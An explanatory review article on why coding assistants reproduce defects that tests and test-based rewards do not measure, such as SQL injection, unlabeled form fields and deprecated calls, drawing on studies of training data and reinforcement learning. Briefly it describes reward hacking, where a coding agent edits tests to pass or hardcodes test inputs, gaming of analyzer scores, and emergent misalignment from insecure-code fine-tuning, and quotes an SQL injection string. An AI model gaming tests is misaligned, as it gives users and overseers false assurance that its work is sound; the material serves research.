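# How coding assistants reproduce defects that tests and rewards do not measure

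## What coding assistants are trained on and what tests do not check

A coding assistant is a large language model that writes code from a request in ordinary language or continues code a programmer has begun. The first GitHub Copilot, in 2021, completed a line or a function at a time. Many current assistants work as coding agents, in which software around the model lets it repeatedly open and edit files, run commands and read the output until it finishes the task or hits a limit. Language models now write a large share of new code, as Kadam notes in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving the code these models generate.

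Developers train and grade the models behind coding assistants largely with tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests cost little, and a machine can run thousands of them without a person reading the code. The models now do very well by this measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. But code that passes its tests can still be insecure, hard to maintain, or unusable with a screen reader, and tests that check only whether the code does what was requested will not detect these defects.

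### How developers make a coding assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a large body of text and public source code, and the model learns to predict each token (a word fragment or symbol) from the ones before it. That objective does not distinguish good code from bad. If most programmers who begin a database query in a certain way finish it unsafely, the unsafe ending is the better prediction. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, describes the raw material as broad programming knowledge mixed with noise, deprecated interfaces and insecure practices. Developers filter this material, but they differ a good deal in how much they disclose about what remains.

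A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as doing what someone asks. Fine-tuning largely corrects this with a far smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Developers may also have people compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. How much the model learns about security or accessibility at this stage depends on whether the people choosing the examples looked for it.

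In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, software compiles them and runs them against tests, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring programs more probable. A test-based reward is a training score that depends only on whether the code passes a set of tests. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that the outcome of compiling and testing is the main reward both for writing code from a description and for fixing reported bugs. It recommends using the results of running the code wherever tests exist, and other signals only as support.

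Some published methods do add such signals. PPO-Coder, for instance, gives credit for structural similarity to a reference solution, and Posterior-GRPO scores the quality of the model's reasoning, but only once the code has passed. SWE-RL drops execution altogether and scores a bug fix by its similarity to a known one. A similarity score might carry some information about security, if the reference solution happens to be secure, but none of these rewards measures security or accessibility directly. (The leading commercial laboratories publish little about their rewards, so most of what outsiders know comes from open research models.)

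Evaluators also use tests to grade the finished model. They usually report pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests. When they sample several programs per task, they report the average.

### Defects in code that works

Researchers mostly take their vocabulary for software quality from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides software product quality into nine characteristics, which arc42, a resource for software architects, lists as functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Ordinary tests check functional suitability. A non-functional defect is a flaw in code that does what the user requested, and it falls under one of the other eight characteristics.

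The boundary between functional suitability and other qualities, such as security, is not sharp. ISO/IEC define functional suitability by the "stated and implied needs" of users, and anyone who requests a sign-up form surely implies that strangers should not be able to read the customer database. In practice, the request and its tests determine which needs count as functional.

A security weakness is a flaw that an attacker may be able to exploit. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes the standard catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, the community-developed Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Each type of weakness has a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. SQL injection ranks second, behind cross-site scripting, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

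An accessibility failure is a barrier that makes a page hard or impossible for people with disabilities to use. The standard used here is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Version 2.2 became an ISO standard in October 2025 (W3C, *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard*, 2025). Its success criteria are testable statements at three levels, of which Level A is the most basic. According to the standard itself (ISO/IEC, 2025), the guidelines cannot cover every kind and degree of disability, so a page can satisfy them all and still be unusable for some people.

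An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. A deprecated API still works, but its maintainers advise against using it and may remove it. Using one does not clearly fit any of the nine characteristics. Maintainability is probably the closest, because whoever updates the program later may have to replace the call. Once the maintainers remove the function, calling it is an ordinary bug. He and colleagues describe a generated registration page that calls an `append` method. Recent versions of pandas, a data-table library, no longer support that method, so the reviewers classify the call under correctness and compatibility.

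### A sign-up form that passes its tests

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a sign-up form, and the tests check only that submitting the form creates a user record. The assistant writes this page:

```html
<form method="post" action="/signup">
  <label>Name <input name="name"></label>
  <input name="email" type="email" placeholder="Email address">
  <button>Sign up</button>
</form>
```

On the server, this function stores the record:

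```python
def sign_up(db, name, email):
    created = datetime.utcnow().isoformat()
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users (name, email, created) VALUES ('"
               + name + "', '" + email + "', '" + created + "')")
```

And this is the test, which starts from an empty table:

```python
def test_sign_up(client, db):
    client.post("/signup", data={"name": "Ana Silva",
                                 "email": "ana@example.com"})
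    assert db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM users").fetchone()[0] == 1
```

The test passes. The code has three defects.

The function builds its command in SQL, the database query language, by joining strings. The name "Ana Silva" produces a valid command, and the record appears. An ordinary customer named "O'Reilly", an example from MITRE's *CWE-89*, gets an error because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the text and cannot parse the rest. Removing apostrophes would prevent the error but store the wrong name.

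Worse harm comes from people who type SQL on purpose. MITRE works through a search for items belonging to the logged-in user. An attacker enters `name' OR 'a'='a` as the item name; the condition is now true for every row, and the query returns everybody's items. On database servers that accept several commands in one call, a different input deletes the whole table. The sign-up form is open to the same kind of attack, and the people it exposes are all those with details in the database, most of whom will never see the code. The usual repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the values separately:

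```python
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users (name, email, created) VALUES (?, ?, ?)",
               (name, email, created))
```

This version passes the same test, with the same result.

The test posts data directly to the server without opening the page, so the form's markup cannot affect the result. The email field has no label, only a pale grey placeholder, "Email address", that disappears when the user starts typing. WCAG success criterion 3.3.2 (Level A) requires labels or instructions wherever a page takes input. People with cognitive, language and learning disabilities benefit most from them, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.2 Labels or Instructions (Level A)*. Users who check the completed form before submitting it can no longer see the placeholder, and W3C's *Form Instructions* adds that the default grey is usually too faint to meet the contrast requirement. Some blind users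 may get no cue at all, because not all screen readers announce placeholders, according to Deque's *The Anatomy of Accessible Forms*.

An automated accessibility check might not catch this either. W3C's *Form field has non-empty accessible name*, a rule for such checks, counts a placeholder as a name that software can read, so the email field passes. According to the same page, criterion 3.3.2 still requires a visible label that does not disappear. Wrapping the field in a `<label>`, as the form already does for the name, would fix the problem.

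Python's deprecated `datetime.utcnow()` returns the current time in UTC but attaches no time zone to it. When Python 3 later has to convert that value into a fixed moment, it assumes the value is in local time. Ganssle (2019), in *Stop using utcnow and utcfromtimestamp*, shows the effect with `utcfromtimestamp()`. On a machine set to New York time, a timestamp converted to a datetime and back comes out 14,400 seconds (four hours) too late. On a machine set to UTC, the same code returns the correct timestamp. Test servers often run on UTC, so even a test that checks the stored time could well miss the defect.

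Suppose the site emails each new user a confirmation link that expires an hour after `created`, and the expiry code makes this conversion. On a server set to New York summer time, the link stays valid for five hours, which is a small security problem. On a server set to Berlin summer time, two hours ahead of UTC, the link has expired before it arrives, so nobody can confirm an account.

Since version 3.12, Python has issued a deprecation warning for the call. In *Fixes for datetime UTC warnings in Python*, Willison reports the warning from one of his own test suites. Warnings do not make tests fail by default, but a project can change its settings so that they do. Wikimedia Phabricator's *datetime.utcnow(), utcfromtimestamp() and utctimetuple() are deprecated since Python 3.12* (2023), a bug report for the Pywikibot library, describes many failures from these warnings. The form's clean test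 result therefore assumes default settings. The Python documentation gives the replacement, `datetime.datetime.now(tz=datetime.UTC)`, and sets no date for removing the old call. If Python removes it, sign-up will stop working for everyone on the new version. Ganssle advises against a blind search-and-replace, because other parts of a program may expect times without a zone.

A static analyzer, which looks for defects in source code without running it, could flag the joined query and the deprecated call. But its findings change the training score only if the developer has included them in the reward.

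### Unrewarded defects and reward hacking

The form above scores 1 under a test-based reward, and so does a version with all three defects repaired. An unrewarded defect is one that does not affect the score that training uses.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method that Masud and colleagues count among the recent alternatives to older methods, the model writes a group of programs for one task. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each program's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight sign-up forms and six pass. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing form gets about +0.58 and each failing form about −1.73. A passing form gets the same +0.58 whether it uses a parameterised query or a joined one. Whether joined queries become rarer or more common over a long training run is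 an empirical question that this calculation doesn't answer.

"Unrewarded" and "non-functional" mean different things. The O'Reilly error is a functional failure that goes unrewarded only because no test uses a name with an apostrophe. If one did, the joined query would score 0. Slowness is a non-functional defect, but the model loses its reward for it wherever the tests have a time limit.

Reward hacking differs from this because the model raises its score by cheating instead of doing the task. A coding agent might edit the test file so that it always passes, or write code that recognises `ana@example.com` and inserts a canned record. Such cheats exist because of the score, but the score isn't needed to explain the joined query. Programmers were writing it long before anyone trained a model on their code, and the model gains nothing by repeating it.

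This matters for the choice of remedy, because even a perfect detector of cheating would leave the email field without its label. Including the label in the score would address the omission but also give the model something new to cheat on. Kadam found that optimising a single automated quality signal encourages gaming. Some fixes satisfied the analyzer but not human reviewers, and some models under reinforcement learning began to produce trivial code, in which an analyzer would presumably find little to flag.

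### From public code back to training data

A defect such as the joined query can pass from one model's training code into the next model's training set. Public code contains many joined queries, so pretraining makes a model likely to produce them, and a program that includes one still receives full reward. An assistant writes one into someone's sign-up form, and a reviewer sees that the tests have passed and merges the change into a public repository. Another developer later collects that code to train the next model.

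He and colleagues illustrate the start of this path with two short programs. The first, from the training data, fetches the weather using `urllib2`, a module that Python 3 does not have. The second, written by a model, looks up a share price using the same module. Such a match shows only an association, and the reviewers stress that model design, the wording of the request and the surrounding code also affect the model's output.

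Filters can keep generated code out of later training sets. A filter is any check that decides which code people keep, merge or use for training, such as a developer's data cleaning, a test suite, an analyzer or a human reviewer. When generated code does return to training, the share of defective code rises from one training set to the next, other things being equal, only if the returning code is defective more often than the code already there.

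## How defects pass from training code into generated code

In pretraining, a model's average loss is lowest when its predictions match the frequencies in its data. Suppose that 100 programs reach the same point in a database query, where 70 join strings and 30 use a placeholder. For each program, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the code that actually followed. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives joining strings a probability of 70%. If the model instead gave 70% to the placeholder, the average loss would be about 0.95, and training would move the model back towards joining strings, even though that is unsafe.

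Generation can then make the majority pattern even more common. Software that always picks the most likely continuation writes the joined query every time, so 70% becomes 100%. Developers often sample at random instead, using a setting called temperature to control how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.8, the 70% becomes about 74%. The surrounding code also matters. If programmers who write careful code at the top of a file also tend to use placeholders further down, a model can learn that too, so the relevant frequencies are those in code similar to the current file.

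### Flawed versions that outlive their fixes

A bug fix changes one repository, but other people may already have forked it (copied the whole project) or pasted the file into another project. Their copies keep the flaw until somebody updates them. If a model's training data includes the corrected original and nine flawed copies, the model trains on the flawed version nine times as often. Developers of training sets usually remove duplicates, which helps. But a fixed file may differ from the flawed one by a single line, so a tool that removes near-duplicates could keep either version.

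*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) measured how much superseded code there is in The Stack v2, a public collection of about 583 million distinct file versions built for training code models. It looked up each version's fingerprint in World of Code, an archive of the histories of nearly all public projects, and searched for commits (saved changes) that had replaced it. It found a newer version for 17% of the file versions. Of these, 17% had been replaced by a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error". About 3% of the whole collection, or some 17 million file versions, therefore already had a published, probable bug fix. Half of the replacing commits date from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before The Stack v2 appeared in 2024.

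The cleaned and deduplicated edition, with 87 million file versions, does better. There the two figures are 10% and 14%, which makes about 1.5% of the total. Jahanshahi and Mockus also searched this edition for known vulnerabilities by CVE number. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry records a particular vulnerability in one product, whereas a CWE entry describes a type of weakness. They found 19,944 file versions, about one in 4,400, whose successors came from commits that mention a CVE. Those commits name 6,947 different CVEs.

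These findings depend on commit messages to identify fixes. When Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 of the supposed bug fixes, three were not clearly fixes. A commit that closes a security hole may also change files that never contained it, so some of the 19,944 versions are probably harmless. But the method may well miss more defects than it wrongly counts, because it finds only those that somebody noticed and repaired. In the full collection, 58% of file versions were never modified after they were created. Jahanshahi and Mockus take that as a sign that few people use this code, and the method can't detect any defects in it.

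### Bugs that models have and have not seen

A model trained on a flawed file will not necessarily reproduce the flaw. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, looked for a link between training on a bug and reproducing it, using 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes from open-source Java projects. Each bug is in a single statement, such as a wrong number or a call to the wrong method, and the fix changes only that statement. These bugs make the code behave incorrectly, unlike a missing label or a joined query that happens to work, but they are relevant here because they slipped past the projects' own tests, and perhaps past reviewers.

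The researchers used a tool called Data Portraits to determine exposure, meaning whether a piece of code was in a model's training data. The tool keeps a compact fingerprint of a large data set by cutting each file into 50-character chunks, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and storing a hash of every chunk. Any 99-character stretch of a file must contain at least one whole chunk, so the researchers extended each short statement to that length with the code on either side. The fingerprint gives a false match about 0.1% of the time.

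The test labels a stretch of code "unseen" if it was absent, together with its surrounding code, from The Stack v2, even if the same mistake appeared there in a different context. The tool can also report both versions of a statement as present when the data held only one, because a match can rest on 50 characters that leave out the edited part.

The pairs fell into four exposure groups. The table gives each group's size and the average number of commits between bug and fix. The last two columns show how often StarCoder2-7B, one of the models in the study, gave the fix a higher score than the bug on two measures of likelihood, which the next paragraphs explain.

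| In the training data | Pairs | Mean commits until the fix | Fix rated higher, minimum probability | Fix rated higher, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 (67%) | 4,735 | 76% | 57% |
| Both versions | 2,169 (13%) | 9,328 | 73% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 6,373 | 68% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 14,152 | 78% | 44% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had the models write the statement themselves. They tested StarCoder2 at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, all trained on The Stack v2, and Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, which were trained on The Stack v2 and other data. Each model received up to 2,048 tokens of the code before the statement and produced five completions at temperature 0.8. A completion counted as a match only if its text was identical to the bug or the fix.

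In every exposure group, more pairs produced only the bug than only the fix. Generated code matched the bug most often when the training data contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. Exposure to the fix had much less effect, raising the rate of correct matches modestly in StarCoder2 and hardly at all in SmolLM3.

The models favoured the bugs even though their training data contained more of the fixes (4,504, against 3,278 bugs), so they were not simply repeating the more common version. They also favoured the bug in the 11,286 pairs where the training data contained neither version. Much of the tendency must therefore come from broader patterns that the models learned from other code. Deleting known buggy lines from the training set would leave those patterns in place.

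Even the comparison between groups is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Bugs that appear alone in the data had survived for an average of 14,152 commits, more than twice the overall average of 6,169. A bug that lasts that long probably looks natural, so a model might write it whether or not it had seen that exact line before.

#### Why some likelihood measures favour the fix

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the buggy and fixed versions, without having it generate code. A model assigns a probability to each token of a statement, and these probabilities can be combined into one score in several ways. Minimum probability uses only the least probable token. By that measure, the fix scored higher in 77–79% of pairs even when the models had seen only the bug. The geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and corrects for length, varied with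 which version the model had seen. For StarCoder2-7B, the fix scored higher in 62% of pairs when the model had seen only the fix, but in 44% when it had seen only the bug.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model can "know" that the fix is more probable and still write the bug because of how sampling works. A simpler explanation fits their numbers about as well. A statement's minimum token probability depends only on its least likely token, while an exact match depends on all of its tokens. If a buggy statement's three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2, and the fixed statement's have 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the fix has the higher minimum. But the chance of writing the whole statement is the product of the three probabilities, which is about 18% for the bug and 12.5% for the fix.

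Exact matching also puts fixes at a disadvantage because they tend to be slightly longer than the bugs, perhaps because a repair often adds an argument or a condition. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a model reproduces a five-token statement 33% of the time and a six-token one 26% of the time. The geometric mean corrects for this difference in length. Ties could also distort comparisons that use the minimum token probability. Both versions share the tokens before the edit, so if the least likely token is among them, the two scores are equal and the result depends on how the researchers broke the tie.

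The effect of exposure varied with the type of bug. For wrong operators, the models favoured the fix whichever version was in their training data. For wrong numbers, the result depended on exposure. After exposure to the fix, Mellum-4B's geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31. After exposure to the bug, it favoured the bug in 102 pairs and the fix in 56. A likely reason is that little in the surrounding code indicates whether a timeout should be 30 or 60. In a small group of bugs involving unary operators, such as a missing "not", the models favoured the bug even when only the fix was in the training data.

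However, Mellum-4B's agreement with StarCoder2-7B is weak evidence. Where the data held both versions or neither, the two models' published scores are identical to two decimal places on every measure except perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, so both measures should always favor the same version, but for Mellum-4B they favor different ones. A copying error in the tables seems more likely than matching scores by coincidence.

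#### Model size and the choice of bugs

The three sizes of StarCoder2 barely differed in how often they wrote bugs. All three were trained to predict public code, and a larger model mostly predicts it more accurately, including the mistakes programmers commonly make. The preceding lines may also lack the information a model of any size would need to choose correctly. The result does not settle what happens in today's products, because the largest of the three had 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all were base models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

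The choice of bugs also biases the comparison. Every buggy statement in the set is what a programmer first wrote there, and the fix came later. The set leaves out the places where the programmer got the line right the first time. A model that imitated programmers perfectly would therefore do badly on this set, even if it wrote no more bugs overall than they do. The finding that models write the bug more often than the fix applies to places where programmers are known to have made mistakes, and does not measure how often models write bugs in code generally.

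In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. They gave each model the file up to the buggy line and examined the first line it wrote. For comparison, they also tested 546 ordinary lines of similar structure, mostly from the same files. GPT-4's output exactly matched the original for 30% of the ordinary lines, but matched the corrected version for only 12% of the buggy lines.

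On the buggy lines, an average model produced 151 completions that matched the fix or were closer to it, and 149 that matched the bug or were closer to it. The measure of closeness combines two string comparisons, and it agreed with human volunteers in 251 of 300 cases. The seven models together wrote the exact fix 495 times and the exact bug 415 times. This conflicts with what Al-Kaswan and colleagues found, even for StarCoder2, which both teams tested and which wrote 31 exact fixes and 27 exact bugs here. The two studies used different collections of bugs, prompts and numbers of completions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The safer reading is that models often reproduce old bugs on such lines, at roughly the rate they write the fix.

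Guo and colleagues infer that a model has memorised code when its output matches that code exactly. They report in their abstract that 44% of the models' bugs were exact copies of the historical ones, but the counts in the paper are 415 of 1,043, or about 40%. GPT-4o exactly reproduced either the buggy or the fixed version of 55% of the once-buggy lines, but only 34% of the ordinary lines. The once-buggy lines should not be easier to reproduce unless they were in the model's training data, and Defects4J has been public for years. The other six models showed no such gap.

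Memorization of the benchmark is unlikely to fully explain the results. Similar patterns appeared on ConDefects, a set of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that the models were less likely to have trained on. Choosing the most typical of several completions did not help much, and only about 51% of the relevant completions were correct. If the bugs were random slips, this method should have removed more of them.

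### Experiments that change the training data

The best evidence that flawed training code causes flawed output comes from training the same model twice, with and without the flawed code. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and checked them all with 686 rules in Semgrep, a static analyzer. Most of the rules concern security, while others cover problems such as dead code and files left open. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions. About a fifth of those, or roughly 1% of the whole set, had a security weakness, and SQL injection was among the most common types.

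Such percentages depend heavily on the analyzer. An earlier study by Siddiq and colleagues found problems in 39% to 97% of functions in three smaller data sets, but its analyzer also counted long lines and bad indentation as problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the full set, and a second copy on the 4.16 million functions left after removing those that were flagged or had syntax errors. Each copy wrote a function for each of the same 551,641 descriptions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% from the second, a fall of 63%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the first copy scored 51% and the second 50%, so removing the flawed examples made no real difference to performance on those tests.

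Improta and colleagues compare the two copies on the same task and report an odds ratio of 6.37. Cases in which only the first copy's function had a flaw were about six times as common as cases in which only the second copy's did. Without this pairing, the odds of a flagged function differ by a factor of about 2.8, which is probably closer to what a user would notice.

The headline figure overstates the improvement in security. Multiplying the total number of issues by the published shares gives a drop in security findings from about 5,000 to about 2,800, or 45%, compared with a drop of roughly 71% in maintainability findings. The training data also does not explain all the defects. The model trained on the full set often left the parentheses off a method call or wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did the same thing, though both mistakes were rare in its human-written training code.

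The experiment used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to grade the results, so it shows only that the second copy learned to avoid what Semgrep flags. Two of the researchers checked 400 findings by hand and judged 97.75% of them genuine. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but the check could not reveal flaws that no rule covers. Even a genuine match may not matter in context. In the paper's example, the first copy hashes a vehicle's listing number with MD5, which is unsafe for signatures, and the second uses SHA-256. Whether MD5 is a security problem here depends on what the program does with the hash.

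The study also covers only one small model and one language, and the researchers trained each copy once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs. Both copies started from a model already trained on two trillion tokens of data that included flaws. Before fine-tuning, Semgrep flagged 7.09% of that model's functions. Fine-tuning on clean examples evidently changed its output a good deal. The study doesn't test the effect of cleaning the pretraining data, which would be much more expensive.

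Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a similar comparison with far weaker results. They trained one copy of CodeT5, an older and smaller model, on 113,811 Python functions, and a second copy on the 106,846 that passed Bandit, an analyzer for security problems. They gave each copy five prompts. Most of the output was broken; one function repeated the same two lines 54 times. The security verdicts differed on only one prompt, which asked for a check that a user exists in a database. The copy trained on everything inserted the name into the query text, and the copy trained on the filtered set used placeholders, although both needed repairs before they would run. This is the expected result, but the abstract's claim that filtering led to fewer security issues rests on this one example.

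Cotroneo and colleagues, whose work Improta and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned models on sets of fewer than 700 functions with varying shares of vulnerable code. The rate of vulnerable output rose faster than the share of vulnerable code in the training data. The experiment imitated an attacker who plants bad examples, so the size of the effect may not carry over to training on millions of ordinary functions.

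Such experiments are uncommon, according to a review by He and colleagues, which found few studies that vary one property of the training data while holding the model and the conditions of use constant. The review sorts 101 reported links between training data and generated code, drawn from 67 of its 114 papers, into 12 families. Much of the other evidence consists of audits of training sets, comparisons between models, and researchers' own explanations for flaws they saw in the output. Most of the literature can therefore show that flawed data and flawed output occur together, but only a minority of studies can establish that one caused the other.

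The coverage is also uneven. Correctness accounts for 61 of the 101 links and has some of the cleanest evidence. In one pretraining experiment, which kept the architecture, the amount of data and the training settings fixed, removing code that failed to compile led to more correct output. Ten papers connect vulnerable training code with insecure output, ranging from audits such as the one by Jahanshahi and Mockus to deliberate poisoning. Only one paper addresses maintainability defects in training code, and it measured only the generated code and suggested uncurated public code as the cause. The review's eight categories of output defect do not include accessibility.

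Not every intervention works. In DataRecipe, a project described by He and colleagues, neither tidying the training code nor correcting its descriptions produced a significant overall improvement. Removing a specific, recognisable flaw seems to have a more predictable effect than improving code in general.

### Copying from the prompt and nearby files

An assistant can also copy a defect from the code in its prompt, without having seen that defect in training. Guo and colleagues open with a case they present as a replicated bug. A Java method compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and needs an iterator for each. The original programmer wrote `p1.getPathIterator(null)` for both, and so did GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may have memorized the file, but it could also have repeated the line above, which makes the same call for the first iterator. People and models can both make that mistake without having seen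 the original code.

Defects that a model copies from the surrounding code need a different remedy from those it learned in training, because cleaner training data would do little to prevent the first kind and a different prompt would do little to prevent the second. Completion studies do not separate the two, since they always supply the surrounding code. Counting exact matches with a historical bug therefore overstates memorisation by an unknown amount.

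Material in the prompt can override what a model would otherwise do. In one benchmark that He and colleagues review, giving models documentation improved their use of rarely seen library functions. But when the search tool retrieved poorly chosen documentation, accuracy fell by 39 percentage points on common functions, which the models had been able to use correctly without it.

Vulnerabilities may pass less easily from prompt to output than wrong names do. A security review of AI4Code, the use of AI for programming tasks, found that models did not learn vulnerabilities from single examples in context. A model can repeat a name from the previous line without understanding it, but to carry an unsafe pattern over to a new task, it must treat one example as the project's convention. A coding agent in an old repository may read dozens of files that all build their queries by joining strings,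 and its behavior there can't be predicted from a finding about single examples.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Training on insecure code can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant provided code with a security hole and did not mention it. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of non-programming questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar effect after training on bad advice in other fields, and largely reversed it by training on a few hundred harmless examples.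 Ordinary training data resembles the data in these experiments only loosely. Semgrep found security weaknesses in about 1% of the functions in the data of Improta and colleagues, whereas nearly every example in the original experiment had one. Code in a public repository is also not an assistant's answer to a trusting user, and most of the programmers who wrote the flaws presumably did not know about them. The closest ordinary case is fine-tuning on assistant answers that contain unnoticed security holes, although these answers are mixed with a much larger number of sound ones. The studies of flawed training code described earlier measured only the code that their models wrote, so they did not test for effects outside programming.

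## What happens to a defect that the reward does not measure

When reinforcement learning starts, the model already writes some share of its programs with a given defect. How a test-based reward changes that share depends largely on whether the defect is more common in programs that pass the tests or in those that fail.

### One prompt in the ideal case

Take a single prompt, such as the request for a sign-up form. Before reinforcement learning, the model writes program y with probability p0(y), and afterwards with probability p(y). Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that chases reward freely can lose other abilities. Suppose, then, that training makes this quantity as large as possible:

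average reward − b × D(p, p0)

The average is over programs drawn from the new model, and b sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) under p. It measures how far p has moved from p0, and it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

To find the best p, define another set of probabilities:

p*(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here r(y) is the program's reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = b log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + b log Z. Substituting that into the first expression turns it into:

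b log Z − b × D(p, p*)

Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the optimum.

If r is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by exp(1/b)/Z and that of every failing program by 1/Z. The ratio between the probabilities of any two passing programs therefore stays the same. If half of the passing sign-up forms joined strings before training, half still do afterwards, however strong the training was.

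### Two numerical cases

Suppose 40% of the model's programs pass at first, and the defect appears in 50% of the passing programs and 70% of the failing ones. The overall defect rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 62%. If training then raises the pass rate to 95%, which requires a b of about 0.3 in the formula, the overall defect rate falls to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 51%.

The defect rate has fallen by 11 percentage points, but programs that work and have the defect have risen from 20% of the output to 47.5%.

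In another case, only 30% of failing programs have the defect and the other numbers stay the same. This could happen if failing programs are often too short or too broken to contain it. The overall rate now rises from 38% to 49%.

| Share of all programs | Defect commoner in failing code: before | After | Defect commoner in passing code: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, with the defect | 20% | 47.5% | 20% | 47.5% |
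| Pass, without it | 20% | 47.5% | 20% | 47.5% |
| Fail, with the defect | 42% | 3.5% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Fail, without it | 18% | 1.5% | 42% | 3.5% |
| All with the defect | 62% | 51% | 38% | 49% |

In both cases, the overall defect rate changes by the rise in the pass rate (55 points) times the difference between the defect rates of passing and failing code (20 points, in one direction or the other). Running an analyzer over all the output would therefore show an improvement in the first case and a worsening in the second, although the passing code is the same in both.

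Users mostly care about code that passes the tests, since they tend to throw the rest away. A coding agent that retries until the tests pass will deliver a program with the defect half the time, both before and after training. If an assistant gets only one attempt per request, training will increase the number of working programs it delivers with the defect and the number without it by the same amount.

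### How one pattern can crowd out another

The penalty keeps the mix of passing programs in place. Without it, every such mix earns the same average reward of 1, and the final mix depends on the sequence of training updates. Developers sometimes train with a weak penalty or none.

Training usually favours whatever is already common. In the simplest version of GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, each possible program has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. An update changes only the scores of programs that the model sampled, so a passing program that the model writes more often has its score raised more often. Equal increases would preserve the ratio between two passing programs' probabilities, but the more common program's score rises more, so the ratio widens.

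For example, suppose a model has three possible outputs: a working program with a joined query (28%), a working program with a placeholder (12%) and a program that fails (60%). With small steps and no penalty, the joined query's share of the passing output rises from 70% to about 88% by the time 95% of programs pass. If the placeholder had started out more common, the same process would have made the joined query rarer. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A real language model has no separate score for each program, but it does select between alternatives at particular tokens, and a similar effect probably occurs there.

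Chance can also shift the model toward one pattern. Suppose the two patterns start out equally common and three programs in a group of eight pass. The chance that all three use the same pattern is one in four, and if they do, the update reinforces only that pattern. The model then samples it more often in the next round. Averaged over many training runs, the split would stay even, but a developer releases one model, and that model may have come to use one pattern much more often than the other.

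*MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k, where pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. One would expect this if training concentrates on fewer of the successful approaches. The studies concern different routes to a correct answer, so they don't show whether the approach that remains is the careful one.

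When all eight programs in a group pass the tests, they get identical scores, and GRPO makes no update for that task. So once a model passes a task reliably, training on that task with a reward based only on tests stops making the defect more or less common.

### Habits that spread from one task to another

The ideal case treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit rewarded on one kind of task can therefore appear on another where it does harm.

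Soubki, Tan and Cranmer demonstrated this with multiple-choice arithmetic in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on questions that came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

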